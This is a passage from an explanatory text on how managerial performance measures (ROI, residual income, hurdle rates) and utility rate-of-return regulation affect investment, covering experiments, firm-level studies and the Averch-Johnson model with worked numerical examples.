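A return below the cost of capital always makes RI negative, but ROI is negative only if the project loses money. Project 1, the safest, always reached the required return and paid between $0.20 and $0.80. Project 2 had a 39% chance of paying at least $0.80 and an 11% chance of paying nothing. Its two worst outcomes are in the first two rows of the table. To choose project 2 over project 1, participants who saw RI had to accept a possible negative result, while those who saw ROI did not.

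Brown and colleagues expected this to matter because of security-potential/aspiration theory, a psychological account of choice under risk. It holds that people first check whether an option is likely to reach an acceptable minimum and, if it is, pay more attention to the highest outcomes. If the minimum is just a positive number, a risky project reaches it more easily under ROI. The researchers predicted a larger effect on cautious people, who worry more about the worst case.

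Participants chose the riskier project in 53% of cases under ROI and 45% under RI, a difference of 0.4 choices out of the five each person made. The p-value of 0.07 appears to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would roughly double it to 0.15, so the evidence for an overall effect is weak.

The participants also rated their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. Brown and colleagues classed the 42 people below the average rating as risk-averse. The table below gives the percentage who chose the riskier project in each pair, with the projects numbered from safest to riskiest.

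| Pair | Risk-averse, RI | Risk-averse, ROI | Others, RI | Others, ROI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 39 | 53 | 52 | 77 |
| 1 or 5 | 26 | 53 | 67 | 65 |
| 2 or 3 | 22 | 42 | 44 | 39 |
| 3 or 4 | 43 | 37 | 41 | 35 |
| 3 or 5 | 52 | 58 | 56 | 61 |
| All pairs | 37 | 48 | 52 | 55 |

The overall gap was 11 points among risk-averse participants and 3 points among the others. This comparison is also uncertain, partly because only 19 of the risk-averse participants saw ROI.

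The results for individual pairs help to test whether the minus signs mattered or whether percentages encouraged risk simply by making the range of outcomes look narrower than dollar amounts do. A narrower-looking range would affect all five pairs, but the riskier project had noticeably more positive outcomes under ROI than under RI in only three of them (1 or 2, 1 or 5, and 2 or 3). Among risk-averse participants, the gaps in these three pairs were 14, 27 and 20 points, compared with −6 and 6 in the other two. This suggests that the minus signs mattered, although the statistical evidence is again weak (p = 0.08, apparently also from a one-sided test). The choice between projects 1 and 2 doesn't fit this explanation well, because the gap there was larger among the less cautious participants (25 points) than among the risk-averse ones.

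A questionnaire after the experiment gives the explanation mixed support. Risk-averse participants who saw ROI rated the lowest payoffs as less important to their choices, as predicted, but those ratings did not reliably predict which projects they chose. Participants who saw ROI also cared less about reaching the required return, but those who cared less tended to make safer choices, so this change in attitude should have reduced risk-taking under ROI.

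Brown and colleagues report reaching the same conclusions with a separate sample of 200 people, who chose between projects with differently shaped distributions. The version published in *Management Science*, *How Return on Investment and Residual Income Performance Measures and Risk Preferences* (2023), also finds that people make riskier choices under ROI and that the effect is concentrated among more risk-averse people.

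The two groups faced the same projects and the same pay, so the design isolates the effect of presentation. It does not test whether managers paid on ROI reject good projects, because participants had to pick one of two projects, and every project had an expected return of nearly three times the cost of capital. Participants also had no existing division whose average return a new project could lower, so the average-return rule did not apply.

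Brown and colleagues suggest that underinvestment under ROI may be less serious than textbooks imply, because ROI encourages managers to take risks. They think this could help explain why firms still use ROI. Their argument holds only if riskier projects are worth more to the owner, as they may be in companies whose managers are too cautious. In the experiment, all projects had the same expected value, so an owner with many projects would have gained nothing from the riskier choices. A greater tolerance for risk also wouldn't help when a manager turns down a safe 15% project to protect a 20% average return.

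The level of the required return may also matter. Brown and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment by Sprinkle, Williamson and Upton, who found that people took more risk when their budget target was very low or very high than when it was moderately high. Suppose one project earns 100 for certain and another earns 50 or 150 with equal probability. If a manager's target is 40, either project will meet it. If the target is 90, only the certain project is sure to meet it, and if it is 140, only the risky one can.

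If managers treat an RI of zero as a target, raising the capital charge could make them more cautious up to some level and more willing to gamble above it. Brown and colleagues used a single required return of 10%, so their experiment cannot show what that level is.

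## Company records and surveys

Company records show how executives invest real money, but firms that choose to base executives' pay on residual income may differ from other firms in many ways. Two early studies of firms that switched to this kind of pay also had conflicting findings about what happened to investment.

Wallace (1997), in *Adopting residual income-based compensation plans*, compared 40 firms that began paying executives on RI with 40 similar firms that did not. He expected the adopters to invest less, because he presumed they had previously based pay on earnings. Biddle and colleagues, including Wallace, report that the adopters' new investment fell by 21% relative to the other firms and their asset sales doubled. The adopters had been investing more than the other firms before the switch, so some may have cut investment only because an expansion had ended.

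*Some New Evidence On Eva Companies* (Kleiman, 1999) found instead that capital spending rose after firms adopted EVA, though more slowly than at firms in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Wallace's 21% is also a relative figure. An adopter that raises its spending by 5% while similar firms raise theirs by 20% invests more than before but falls behind its peers. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from the choice of benchmark.

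### Sorting adopters by their previous measure

Balachandran proposed another explanation, based on the comparison of the three measures described earlier. Firms that replace earnings with RI should invest less, while those that replace ROI should invest more if they earn more than the cost of capital. In a sample that mixes both kinds, average investment could fall, rise or stay the same, depending on how many of each it contains.

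Balachandran searched proxy statements, the documents that American companies send to shareholders before a vote, and found 181 firms that had begun to use residual income in their top executives' pay between 1986 and 1998. Of the 147 with usable financial data, 56 had previously used return on investment (ROI) and 67 had used earnings. He could not identify the earlier measure for the other 24. He counted firms that had used both ROI and earnings as ROI firms.

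He then looked up the firms in the two earlier studies. Of Wallace's 30 firms whose earlier measure he could identify, 18 had switched from earnings and 12 from ROI. Of 41 of Kleiman's firms, 20 had switched from earnings and 21 from ROI. Wallace was therefore more likely than Kleiman to find a fall in investment.

Balachandran tested the idea on his own sample of firms with a difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts the change in one group from the change in another. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as an economic boom, cancels out. The averages below show investment minus asset sales, as a percentage of the firm's assets at the start of the year.

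| Previous measure | Three years before RI | Two years before | One year before | First year of RI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | 8.8 | 10.9 | 8.8 | 7.6 |
| ROI | 8.8 | 8.6 | 9.4 | 12.2 |

For each group, he compared the change in the first year of RI with an earlier change under the old measure, from three years before the switch to two years before. He skipped the year in between because managers who knew that RI was coming could have held back in order to show an improvement later. The calculation, in percentage points of assets, is

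former earnings firms: (7.6 − 8.8) − (10.9 − 8.8) = −3.3

former ROI firms: (12.2 − 9.4) − (8.6 − 8.8) = 3.0

difference: 3.0 − (−3.3) = 6.3.

Balachandran's own estimate, which limits the influence of extreme values, is 6.2 points. Four other versions, with different control variables or comparison firms, give between 5.3 and 6.0. When he pooled the two groups, their opposite movements largely cancelled, and investment fell by only 0.3 to 0.5 points, which he could not distinguish from zero.

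These figures also allow a rough check on whether the mix of firms explains the earlier conflict. If former earnings firms change by −3.3 points and former ROI firms by 3.0, Wallace's mix gives an average of 0.6 × (−3.3) + 0.4 × 3.0 = −0.8 points, and Kleiman's gives about −0.1. For firms that invest around 9% of their assets a year, a fall of 0.8 points cuts investment by about 9%, less than half of Wallace's 21%. The mix of firms therefore probably explains only part of the gap.

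### How strong the evidence is

The difference between the groups is more reliable than the change within either one. Without control variables, only the fall among former earnings firms is statistically significant. With Wallace's controls, only the rise among former ROI firms is significant, and with a fuller set of controls, neither change is. When Balachandran compared each adopter with a non-adopter similar in industry, performance and size, the difference between the groups was 5.4 points, but it was significant only at the 10% level in a one-sided test.

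More than a third of the 6.3 points comes from the years before the switch. Former earnings firms happened to raise their investment sharply between the third and second year before they adopted RI, which makes their later fall look larger. From the last year under the old measure to the first year of RI, investment changed by −1.2 points at these firms and 2.8 points at the others, a difference of 4.0.

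A few firms with large changes also seem to account for much of the average. Between the year before RI and the first year of RI, median investment rose by about one point in both groups, from 6.1% to 7.0% of assets at former earnings firms and from 6.5% to 7.5% at former ROI firms. After allowing for the earlier trend and for matched firms, Balachandran finds a difference in medians of 1.8 points, about a third of the difference in averages. His measure includes acquisitions as well as spending on plant and equipment, so a single large takeover can greatly change a firm's figure.

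Under the average-return rule, former ROI firms with returns below the cost of capital should cut their investment after switching to RI, so leaving them out should make the rise among the rest larger. When Balachandran left them out, the rise was 2.8 points instead of 3.0. This doesn't refute the rule, because a company with a high overall return can still have weak divisions, but it doesn't support the part of the rule that distinguishes it from a simple ranking of the three measures.

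The results for research and development are more favourable. Ordinary accounts deduct research spending immediately, so it lowers earnings, ROI and RI alike, and a switch between these measures should not affect it. Balachandran found no change in research spending in either the pooled or the divided sample. A general change in strategy at the adopting firms would probably have changed research spending too.

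Many companies switched only partially to residual income. Only about 40% of the adopters made it the sole measure in the pay contract, and about 57% let the board adjust bonuses at its discretion. If partial adoption weakened the incentive, a complete switch could have a larger effect than Balachandran measured.

### Firms choose their measures for a reason

Suppose a board plans to build several new plants and knows they will lower the company's average return at first. It stops judging executives by ROI so that they won't resist the plan. Investment rises after the switch, but the plan caused both the investment and the change of measure.

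Balachandran recognises this problem in general terms. He argues that an unobserved cause cancels out of his comparison if it affects former ROI firms and former earnings firms equally, and that existing theory identifies no cause that affects them differently. But the board's plan would be such a cause, because only firms that use ROI need to drop it before expanding. He also grants that his results fit the explanation "you pay for what you expect to get" as well as the reverse.

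Boards appear to consider investment when they choose performance measures. Bloomfield, Gipper and colleagues (2020) found that firms with more intangible investment and more growth opportunities are more likely to pay executives on revenue or on earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. These measures leave out many of the costs of investing, so an executive can invest without losing part of a bonus. If boards choose measures this way, a simple comparison of firms that use different measures cannot separate the effect of the measure from the effect of the investment plans that led the board to choose it.

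Company accounts also omit the projects that managers turned down. A former ROI firm that invested little may have rejected good projects or had no good projects available. The theory concerns the NPV of each project, but the accounts record only total spending. Biddle and colleagues make the same point about Wallace's adopters, whose cuts raised value if the abandoned projects earned less than the cost of capital and lowered it if they earned more.

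### Adopters and similar firms that did not adopt

Researchers can reduce the bias that arises because firms choose whether to adopt a plan by comparing adopters with firms that looked equally likely to adopt. Hogan and Lewis (2005), in *Long-Run Investment Decisions, Operating Performance, and Shareholder Value Creation*, did this for firms that adopted economic profit plans (another name for residual-income plans) between 1983 and 1996. They selected the comparison firms using a statistical model that predicts adoption from a firm's operations, organisation, finances and pay.

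The adopters changed their investment and performed better than before, but the comparison firms improved by a similar amount. If adopters' average return rises from 10% to 12%, and so does the average return of non-adopters that were equally likely to adopt, the plan has added nothing on average. Kleiman reported that EVA adopters outperformed the median firm in their industry by 28.8% over four years. Hogan and Lewis's result suggests that at least some of this advantage may be due to the kind of firm that adopts, since adopters were already larger and more profitable than was typical in their industries.

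Hogan and Lewis then divided the adopters by whether the model had predicted that they would adopt. Among the firms predicted to adopt, those that did reduced their capital and became more profitable than those that kept a traditional plan. Firms that adopted against the prediction did no better than firms that kept their old plans as predicted. RI plans may therefore help some firms and not others. The comparison still can't rule out differences outside the model, because a board that declines a plan its peers accept may know something about its own firm's prospects.

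A later extension of Wallace's work, *The Long-Term Effect of Economic Value Added Adoption on the Firm’s Business* (2019), covers 89 EVA adopters and uses data from 1981 to 2012. It criticises Wallace's statistical model for including the comparison firms without comparing each adopter with its own match. With that corrected, new investment still fell after adoption, but asset sales did not change. The adopters also paid less to shareholders and generated less revenue per unit of assets, whereas Wallace had found that both rose.

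The fall in new investment is therefore the more repeatable result, but it is unclear whether it benefited shareholders. If the adopters had stopped wasting capital, they would probably have earned more revenue from their assets and returned the surplus money. The 2019 results fit better with managers cutting investment to reduce the capital charge, regardless of what the projects were worth. As the examples with straight-line depreciation showed, RI can reward such cuts in a single year even when the abandoned project has a positive NPV.

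*Using residual income to refine the relationship between earnings growth and stock returns* (Balachandran and Mohanram, 2010) provides evidence on earnings-based pay from a much larger sample of 105,559 yearly records from 11,979 American firms between 1975 and 2008. It divides each firm's earnings growth into growth in RI and the amount that extra capital would have earned at the cost of capital, with smaller adjustments for changes in interest and risk. If earnings rise by 10 after a firm adds 150 of capital at a cost of 10%, the extra capital accounts for 15, so RI has fallen by 5.

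Earnings growth that came mostly from added capital was more likely to reverse, and firms with more of it had lower stock returns the following year. In a companion study, Balachandran and Mohanram found that boards nevertheless gave this kind of growth more weight in chief executives' pay than they gave growth in RI. This fits the theoretical prediction that paying for earnings encourages overinvestment, but it isn't direct proof. Share prices may have fallen after an expansion because investors had expected too much of projects that still had a positive NPV.

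### Hurdle rates above the cost of capital

Head offices also limit investment directly by setting hurdle rates. Poterba and Summers (1995) surveyed the chief executives of large American companies for *A CEO Survey of US Companies' Time Horizons and Hurdle Rates* and found an average hurdle rate of 12.2% after inflation. With inflation at 4%, that is about 16.7% in nominal terms, well above most companies' cost of capital.

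Surveys like this one cover different companies at different times. *Corporate Discount Rates* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025) follows the same companies over many years, using conference calls in which executives answer questions from investors and analysts. The research team read 74,000 paragraphs from calls held between 2002 and 2021 and recorded a hurdle rate only when an executive stated it as the minimum return for investing. In early 2014, for example, the software company Intuit put its cost of capital at 9% to 9.5% and its hurdle rate at 15%.

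Gormsen and Huber collected 2,728 hurdle rates from 1,284 firms, with an average of 15.7%. They report that average rates were roughly similar in earlier surveys, including those by Poterba and Summers and by Jagannathan, Matsa and colleagues (2016). They also recorded 2,673 estimates that firms had made of their own cost of capital, so they could measure the gap between the two rates without estimating the cost of capital themselves.

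Part of the gap comes from the way companies forecast cash flows. Suppose a project costs 1,000 and earns 150 a year forever, but head office will spend 40 a year administering it. If the forecast leaves out the 40, the project appears to return 15% when it returns 11%. A company with a 10% cost of capital could then use a 14% hurdle and accept exactly the right projects of this kind. Gormsen and Huber found that among firms whose forecasts include all overhead, hurdle rates were much closer to the cost of capital, though still above it. Their summary of the research, *Firms’ Discount Rates and Investment* (2025), puts the average gap at 3 percentage points.

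When a firm's gap was one point wider, its investment rate over the following year was 0.8 points lower. Gormsen and Huber obtained this estimate after allowing for the firm's stock-market value, analysts' forecasts of its cash flow and several other characteristics. The estimate can't show that raising a hurdle rate causes the whole difference, because executives may raise the rate when they see fewer good projects ahead. Firms with higher hurdle rates also reported higher returns on their completed projects, as one would expect if the hurdles screened out weaker ones.

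Companies change their hurdle rates slowly. Over periods of less than two years, Gormsen and Huber found no link between changes in a firm's estimated cost of capital and changes in its hurdle rate. Over three to four years, a one-percentage-point rise in the cost of capital was associated with a rise of only 0.25 points in the hurdle rate, and only about a third of firms had changed their hurdle rate. The cost of capital and the hurdle rate moved almost together only over periods of more than ten years. Most firms had updated their estimate of the cost of capital within a year or two, so outdated estimates don't explain the delay.

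A fixed hurdle rate costs a firm more when capital gets cheaper. Suppose a firm keeps a 13% hurdle while its cost of capital falls from 10% to 8%. Before and after the fall, it rejects a project that costs 100 and earns 12 a year forever. The NPV it gives up rises from 12 ÷ 0.10 − 100 = 20 to 12 ÷ 0.08 − 100 = 50. Gormsen and Huber estimate that the average gap between American firms' hurdle rates and their cost of capital widened from 3 percentage points in 2002 to 5 in 2020. They calculate that this widening is large enough to explain most of a shortfall in American investment that other economists had estimated at 20% of the capital stock by 2019.

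On the calls, many executives defended stable hurdle rates as protection against empire building, one of the theoretical reasons given earlier for a high hurdle. The gap was also larger at firms with little competition, with financial or organisational constraints, or with more firm-specific risk. Some of these differences could serve the owners. For instance, if managers can supervise only a few projects, a high hurdle can reserve their time for the best ones. Weak competition, by contrast, lets a firm survive while rejecting good projects but gives the owners no reason to want them rejected.

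### What executives report about themselves

Hurdle rates from conference calls are self-reported, but outsiders can check them. Analysts compare the stated rates with later results, and lawyers use statements from the calls as evidence in lawsuits. The stated rates are also linked to the firms' later investment, which is a further reason to believe them. Only about 3% of calls contained a figure that Gormsen and Huber could use, and the firms that gave one were larger than average. The data therefore describe large listed companies better than small or private ones.

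Surveys cover companies that don't discuss their rates in public, but the results can be hard to reconcile. Gormsen and Huber cite a 1998 survey by Bruner and colleagues in which 89% of firms said they used the cost of capital as their discount rate, which is hard to square with an average gap of 3 points between the two. In a 2007 survey by Meier and Tarhan, 48% of firms had changed their hurdle rate between 2000 and 2003. In a 2022 survey by Graham, 41% had not changed theirs by a full point in ten years.

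Slides for *Sticky Discount Rates*, a related paper by Fukui, Gormsen and Huber, warn against reading a trend into such averages, because the surveys record different kinds of discount rate and cover different firms. If one survey reaches mostly utilities and the next mostly software companies, the average can rise even if no firm has changed its rate. Only repeated answers from the same firm can show that it kept its hurdle rate fixed while its cost of capital fell.

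Executives' own answers may be the only evidence of decisions that leave no trace in the accounts. For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed 20 more. To meet an earnings target, 80% said they would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% said they would delay a new project, even if that meant a small loss of value. To make earnings smoother, 78% said they would give up value.

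This does not contradict the prediction that managers judged on earnings invest too much. That prediction concerns managers who want the highest possible earnings from projects with steady profits, while these executives wanted to reach a particular figure in a particular quarter. Suppose the target is 100, and a project has an NPV of 50 but start-up costs that will reduce this quarter's earnings by 20. An executive who expects earnings of 130 without the project can start it and still meet the target. One who expects 110 without the project would finish at 90 with it, and so has a reason to wait. One who expects 60 will miss the target either way and gains nothing by waiting.

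The same executive may therefore overinvest in some quarters and underinvest in others, and a yearly average such as Balachandran's would hide much of this variation. The survey shows that many executives regard the sacrifice as acceptable and will admit it to researchers, but it doesn't measure how often they face the choice or how much value they give up. Executives might understate a practice that harms shareholders, or overstate it if they blame the stock market for decisions they would have made anyway.

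## Regulated utilities: a limit on returns that rewards capital

High hurdle rates, and ROI targets in profitable divisions, give companies reasons to invest less. Electricity and gas utilities often face a rule that uses the same ratio of profit to capital but gives them a reason to invest more. A utility is usually the only company with wires or pipes in its area, so customers can't switch if it overcharges. In the United States, state commissions therefore set the prices of privately owned utilities. *Cost of Service Regulation of Electricity Distribution Services in the U.S.* (Joskow and Schmalensee, 2024) reports that these utilities serve almost three-quarters of the country's retail electricity customers. The commission is the principal, acting for the customers, and the utility is the agent.

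Under rate-of-return regulation, the commission works out how much revenue the utility needs in a year:

revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + allowed return × rate base.

The rate base is the book value of the capital the commission has approved. In an example from *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2025), a utility with a rate base of $10 billion and an allowed return of 8% can collect $800 million a year for its lenders and shareholders. The utility also recovers its operating costs but earns no profit on them.

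Joskow (2007) explains in *Regulation of Natural Monopoly* that by the end of the Second World War most American regulators calculated the rate base from the original cost of the assets, less straight-line depreciation. If the allowed return equals the cost of capital, the payments for depreciation and return have a present value equal to the original outlay. The same present-value identity underlies residual income.

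If the allowed return is higher than the cost of capital, every approved investment has a positive NPV for the utility, whether or not it benefits customers. Suppose the utility spends 1,000 on equipment that lasts three years, the cost of capital is 10% and the allowed return is 12%. Each year, customers pay 2% of book value above the cost of capital. These payments are 20, 13.3 and 6.7, with a present value of 34.2. If the utility had spent the 1,000 on wages or fuel, it would have recovered only the 1,000.

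Investors' valuations suggest that allowed returns have usually been higher than the cost of capital. If investors pay 120 for a company with a rate base of 100, they expect it to earn a higher return on that 100 than they could get elsewhere at the same risk. Joskow reports that American electric utilities have been worth more than their book value in most periods.

### The Averch-Johnson model

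Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, analysed how a monopoly responds to a limit on its return, and applied the result to American telephone and telegraph companies. In the version that Joskow sets out, the company uses capital K, which never wears out, and operating inputs L, such as labour or fuel, at a price of w. Its revenue is R(K, L), the cost of capital is r and the allowed return is s. The limit is

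(R − wL)/K ≤ s.

Multiplying by K and subtracting rK from both sides gives

R − wL − rK ≤ (s − r)K.

The left side is the company's residual income. The regulator limits the rate of return to s, but the owners care about total residual income, which can be at most s − r per unit of capital. If an unregulated monopoly would earn a return above s, the company does best by using the most capital on which it can still earn s.

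To find the mix of inputs, let λ be the profit the company would gain if the regulator let it earn one more unit of money. The company maximises

R − wL − rK − λ(R − wL − sK).

Writing R_K and R_L for the revenue added by one more unit of each input, the first-order conditions are

R_K − r − λ(R_K − s) = 0 and R_L − w − λ(R_L − w) = 0.

λ can't equal 1, because the first condition would then require s = r. The second condition therefore gives R_L = w, so the company values operating inputs at their true price. The first gives

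R_K = r − [λ/(1 − λ)](s − r).

Joskow's chapter prints 1 + λ in this formula, but its first-order conditions lead to 1 − λ. The second-order conditions for a maximum require λ to be between 0 and 1, so R_K is less than r. The company therefore acts as though capital were cheaper than it is, and uses more capital and less of the operating inputs than the cheapest way of producing the same output would require.

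For example, let L be yearly operating spending, so w = 1. The company produces √(10KL) units a year and can sell q units at a price of 0.40 − q/10,000. With a 10% cost of capital, the cheapest way to produce each unit is to use 1 of capital and 0.10 of operating spending, for a total yearly cost of 0.20.

| | No regulation | 16% limit | 12.5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,375 |
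| Price | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Operating spending | 100 | 96 | 86 |
| Capital used | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,200 |
| Capital in the cheapest mix | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,375 |
| Avoidable yearly cost | 0 | 6 | 31 |
| Company's profit after the cost of capital | 100 | 90 | 55 |
| Customers' gain over what they pay | 50 | 72 | 95 |

Under the 16% limit, the company uses 300 more capital than it needs for its output. The extra capital costs 30 a year and saves only 24 in operating spending, but it enlarges the rate base, which allows a larger profit. If the company met the limit with the cheapest mix of capital and operating spending, it would sell 1,400 units at 0.26 and make a profit of 84 instead of 90. In this example λ is 0.375, so the company treats capital as though it cost 10% − 0.6 × 6% = 6.4%.

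The company doesn't gain by buying equipment it never uses, although *The Averch-Johnson Effect*, a set of university lecture notes, describes this as one possible response to the limit. An unregulated monopoly that bought 250 of useless capital would bring its return down from 20% to 16%, but its profit would be only 75. The company does better to use the extra capital to replace some operating spending, as in a result by Bailey that Joskow reports.

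A stricter limit makes the mix of inputs worse. At 12.5%, the company acts as though capital cost 3.9%, and avoidable cost rises to 31. Customers still benefit because the price falls. The combined gains of the company and its customers are 150 without regulation, 162 at a limit of 16% and about 150 at 12.5%. Joskow cites proofs that some intermediate limit is best, but the regulator could find it only if it knew the company's technology and demand, and with that knowledge it could require the cheapest mix instead.

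Averch and Johnson also found that a regulated company may enter other regulated markets at a loss, because the capital it uses there raises the total profit it is allowed to earn. In the example, any side business that returned more than 6.4% would be worthwhile if its capital counted toward the rate base. The company could therefore drive out competitors whose costs are lower than its own.

The same company would do the opposite if its owners told it to maximise ROI. Its return would rise from 20% towards 40% as it raised the price and shrank almost to nothing. As in the earlier plant example, it would act as though capital cost more than it does, whereas a company that maximises profit under a limit on ROI acts as though capital cost less.

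### Refused spending and delayed reviews

Besides setting a rate of return, real regulators require utilities to keep standard accounts, compare their costs with those of similar companies and sometimes hire experts to examine their spending. Joskow stresses that they can also "disallow" costs they consider unreasonable, which the utility then can't recover from customers. The utility that gained 34.2 from an approved investment of 1,000 would lose 1,000 if the commission disallowed it after the money was spent, so a chance of disallowance above 3.3% would make the investment unattractive. The same risk could discourage the utility from buying equipment that customers need, if it feared that the commission might misjudge the purchase.

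Prices also stay fixed between reviews, which American regulators call rate cases, and the utility keeps any money it saves in the meantime. In the example with a 16% limit, a company that switched to the cheapest mix without changing its output would save 6 a year until the next review. After the review, its profit could be at most 6% of 1,200, or 72, compared with 90 before the switch. The delay therefore weakens the preference for capital most when reviews are rare, as economists also found when they added delays to the model.

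Utilities can exploit the delay too. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that the returns regulators approved adjusted more quickly to rising interest rates than to falling ones. Utilities can usually choose when to ask for a review, and have little reason to ask when their capital has become cheaper. With each additional year between reviews, the gap between the approved return on shareholders' money and the yield on government bonds tended to be 0.14 percentage points wider.

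Joskow's broader objection is that the model leaves out managers who make too little effort to control costs. They are the main source of the waste that worries policymakers and that studies of regulation and privatisation have found. Averch and Johnson's company gets the most output it can from its inputs and is inefficient only in the proportions it chooses.

### Early tests on power stations

By the late 1970s, three studies of American power stations had claimed to find the effect and one had claimed to reject it. McKay (1978) rebuilt much of their data in *Two Essays on the Economics of Electricity Supply* and found none of the four studies convincing.

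Courville estimated how much more electricity plants built between 1948 and 1966 would generate with additional capital and with additional fuel. He compared the ratio of these gains with the ratio of the prices of capital and fuel, and concluded that the plants had too much capital. But he measured capital by the total cost of the plant, which depends heavily on its size. A utility has to build enough capacity for the busiest hour of the year, and capacity that sits idle at other times doesn't replace any fuel. McKay argues that a test should examine spending on equipment that does replace fuel, by getting more electricity from each unit of it.

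He also applied Courville's equation to 29 plants that belonged to cities or the federal government or were in Texas, which had no statewide regulator. The estimated contribution of capital was indistinguishable from zero. Taken literally, this would mean that plants largely outside the regulation were at least as overcapitalised as those under it, so the method was probably measuring something else.

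Petersen found that plants under stricter regulation had higher costs, and that capital made up a larger share of those costs. McKay argues that fuel explains the difference instead. All seven Texan plants in the sample burned only gas, compared with 4 of the 46 in states with statewide regulation. Gas plants cost less to build than plants that can burn coal. The Texan utilities probably chose gas because it was available nearby, since utilities in Louisiana, a regulated state with plenty of gas, overwhelmingly chose it too.

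Spann found that λ was not zero and inferred that regulated utilities had chosen inefficient inputs. McKay showed that this inference fails once the model includes taxes, because a property tax makes capital more expensive and can offset the incentive to use too much of it. When McKay applied Spann's method to reconstructed data, he could not reject the value of λ that would leave the choice of inputs undistorted. Boyes used a similar method on a different sample and found no sign that the limit affected utilities, but McKay thought Boyes's study misrepresented the technology in the same way as Spann's.

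In his own test, McKay compared the cost of more fuel-efficient equipment with the value of the fuel it would save, for 39 plants. At the capital costs of 6% to 8% that other researchers had used, he found no evidence that the plants had too much capital. They appeared to minimise cost only if the cost of capital was between 16.4% and 18.6% a year, and at lower rates they seemed to have invested too little in efficiency. However, his estimate of the cost of efficiency was imprecise (a coefficient of 0.37 with a standard error of 0.28). The test would also miss a utility that retired old plants too early or built unnecessary power lines. McKay concluded that researchers would need very different data to settle the question.

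### Returns and investment in American rate cases

Dunkle Werner and Jarvis assembled such data from four decades of rate cases for the major American electricity and gas utilities. In a 2025 working paper that has not been peer-reviewed, they estimate that approved returns on equity (the shareholders' part of the capital) exceeded the cost of equity by one to five percentage points over the past three decades. The range is wide because nobody can observe that cost, which is the return shareholders require.

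They tested whether higher returns lead to more capital by comparing changes in the approved return from one rate case to the next with changes in the same utility's assets. Comparing changes removes the effect of permanent differences between utilities and between states. They also controlled for national conditions in each month.

| Effect of a one-point wider gap | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
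| Capital assets | +3.4% | 1.2 |
| Rate base approved in the next case | +2.6% | 0.9 |
| Total operating costs | −1.5% | 1.2 |

The evidence of extra capital was clearest for local distribution networks. The estimates for power stations and long-distance lines were also positive, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. In the abstract of another version of the paper, Dunkle Werner and Jarvis put the effect on capital assets at 2% to 4%.

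They present this as potential evidence for the Averch-Johnson effect, but the 1962 model predicts that a higher allowed return reduces capital. In the example, raising the limit from 12.5% to 16% cuts capital from 2,200 to 1,500, because fewer units can earn the higher rate. Their result fits the simpler reasoning about the 1,000 investment better. If the commission raises prices to cover whatever capital it approves, a higher allowed return gives the utility more reason to seek approval. The study therefore supports the claim that excess returns encourage utilities to own capital, but it does not confirm Averch and Johnson's account of what limits the amount.

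The result may also have other causes. A commission that wants more investment, perhaps to create jobs, might approve a higher return to pay for it. And the utility may have bought some of the extra assets from another company, which would enlarge its rate base without adding equipment to the network.

Dunkle Werner and Jarvis estimate that excess returns cost customers about $7 billion a year on average, with a range of $3 billion to $11 billion. Most of this comes from the higher return itself, and relatively little from the additional capital. The study does not show that American utilities have too much equipment overall. Local market power and difficulty getting permits can lead them to build too little, and these effects may outweigh the incentive to build too much.

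### Changing what the utility is paid for

*Rate of Return Equals Cost of Capital* (2025), published by the campaign group American Economic Liberties Project, proposes lowering the allowed return to the cost of capital. The utility would then gain nothing from making an unnecessary investment or from avoiding one. Lowering the return to slightly above the cost of capital would bring the distortion close to its worst in the 1962 model, whereas the evidence from rate cases suggests that it would make utilities want less capital. If the regulator mistakenly set the return below the cost of capital, investors would have no reason to finance equipment that customers need.

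Dunkle Werner and Jarvis discuss updating the return automatically when market rates change, so that utilities gain less from choosing the date of a review. Vermont and California have used such rules, which pass on about half of a change in market rates. That is close to what regulators in other states eventually do anyway, so a rule of this kind would not close the gap by itself.

A price cap removes the link between profit and capital. If the regulator fixed the price at 0.28 and stopped limiting the return, the company in the example could sell 1,200 units using the cheapest mix and keep the 6 it saved. But the right price is hard to choose. If the regulator knows only that the lowest possible cost is either 0.20 or 0.25 a unit, it has to allow 0.25 to keep a high-cost company in business, and a low-cost company then makes a profit of 0.05 on every unit. Reimbursing actual costs would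 avoid this profit but give managers no reason to economise.

Joskow explains that the best arrangement usually lies between these extremes, with a price that depends partly on actual costs. If a company keeps half of any saving below 0.25 and its cost is 0.20, it charges 0.225. The regulator can do better by offering a choice of contracts. A low-cost company then picks one that lets it keep most of its savings, while a high-cost company picks one that reimburses more of its costs but gives it less incentive to cut them.

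Reforms based on total expenditure, or "totex", treat capital and operating spending alike. Suppose a utility can relieve an overloaded line by spending 1,000 on new equipment or 900 on payments to customers who use less power at busy times. Under the original rule, with a 12% return and a 10% cost of capital, the utility gains 34.2 from the equipment and nothing from the payments. The regulator could instead add 60% of either amount to the rate base for three years and let the utility recover the other 40% at once.

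| Utility's gain | Equipment for 1,000 | Payments of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 34.2 | 0 |
| 60% of all spending in the rate base | 20.5 | 18.5 |
| Same, and the utility keeps 30% of savings below 1,000 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

Equal treatment removes most of the preference for equipment, but the utility still gains slightly more from the more expensive option because the allowed return is too high. If it can keep part of the saving, it chooses the cheaper option instead. The regulator then has to set the budget of 1,000 without relying too much on the utility's forecast, because a utility that persuaded it to allow 1,200 would collect another 60 without saving anything more.

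A utility can also keep its costs under a fixed price or a shared budget by postponing repairs, like the plant manager whose bonus depended only on production. A regulator that rewards lower spending therefore also has to measure reliability and tie the utility's revenue to it, for example by reducing that revenue when customers lose power more often than an agreed standard allows.

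## Automated advertising bidders with return targets

Online advertisers often give their bidding software a return-on-spend target, which is a minimum ratio of total value obtained to total money spent. This target is a floor, unlike the ceiling a regulator sets when it limits a utility's return. The software obtains as much value as it can while meeting the target. It spends more than is profitable if the target is too low, and too little if the target is too high.

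### What the advertiser sets and what the software maximises

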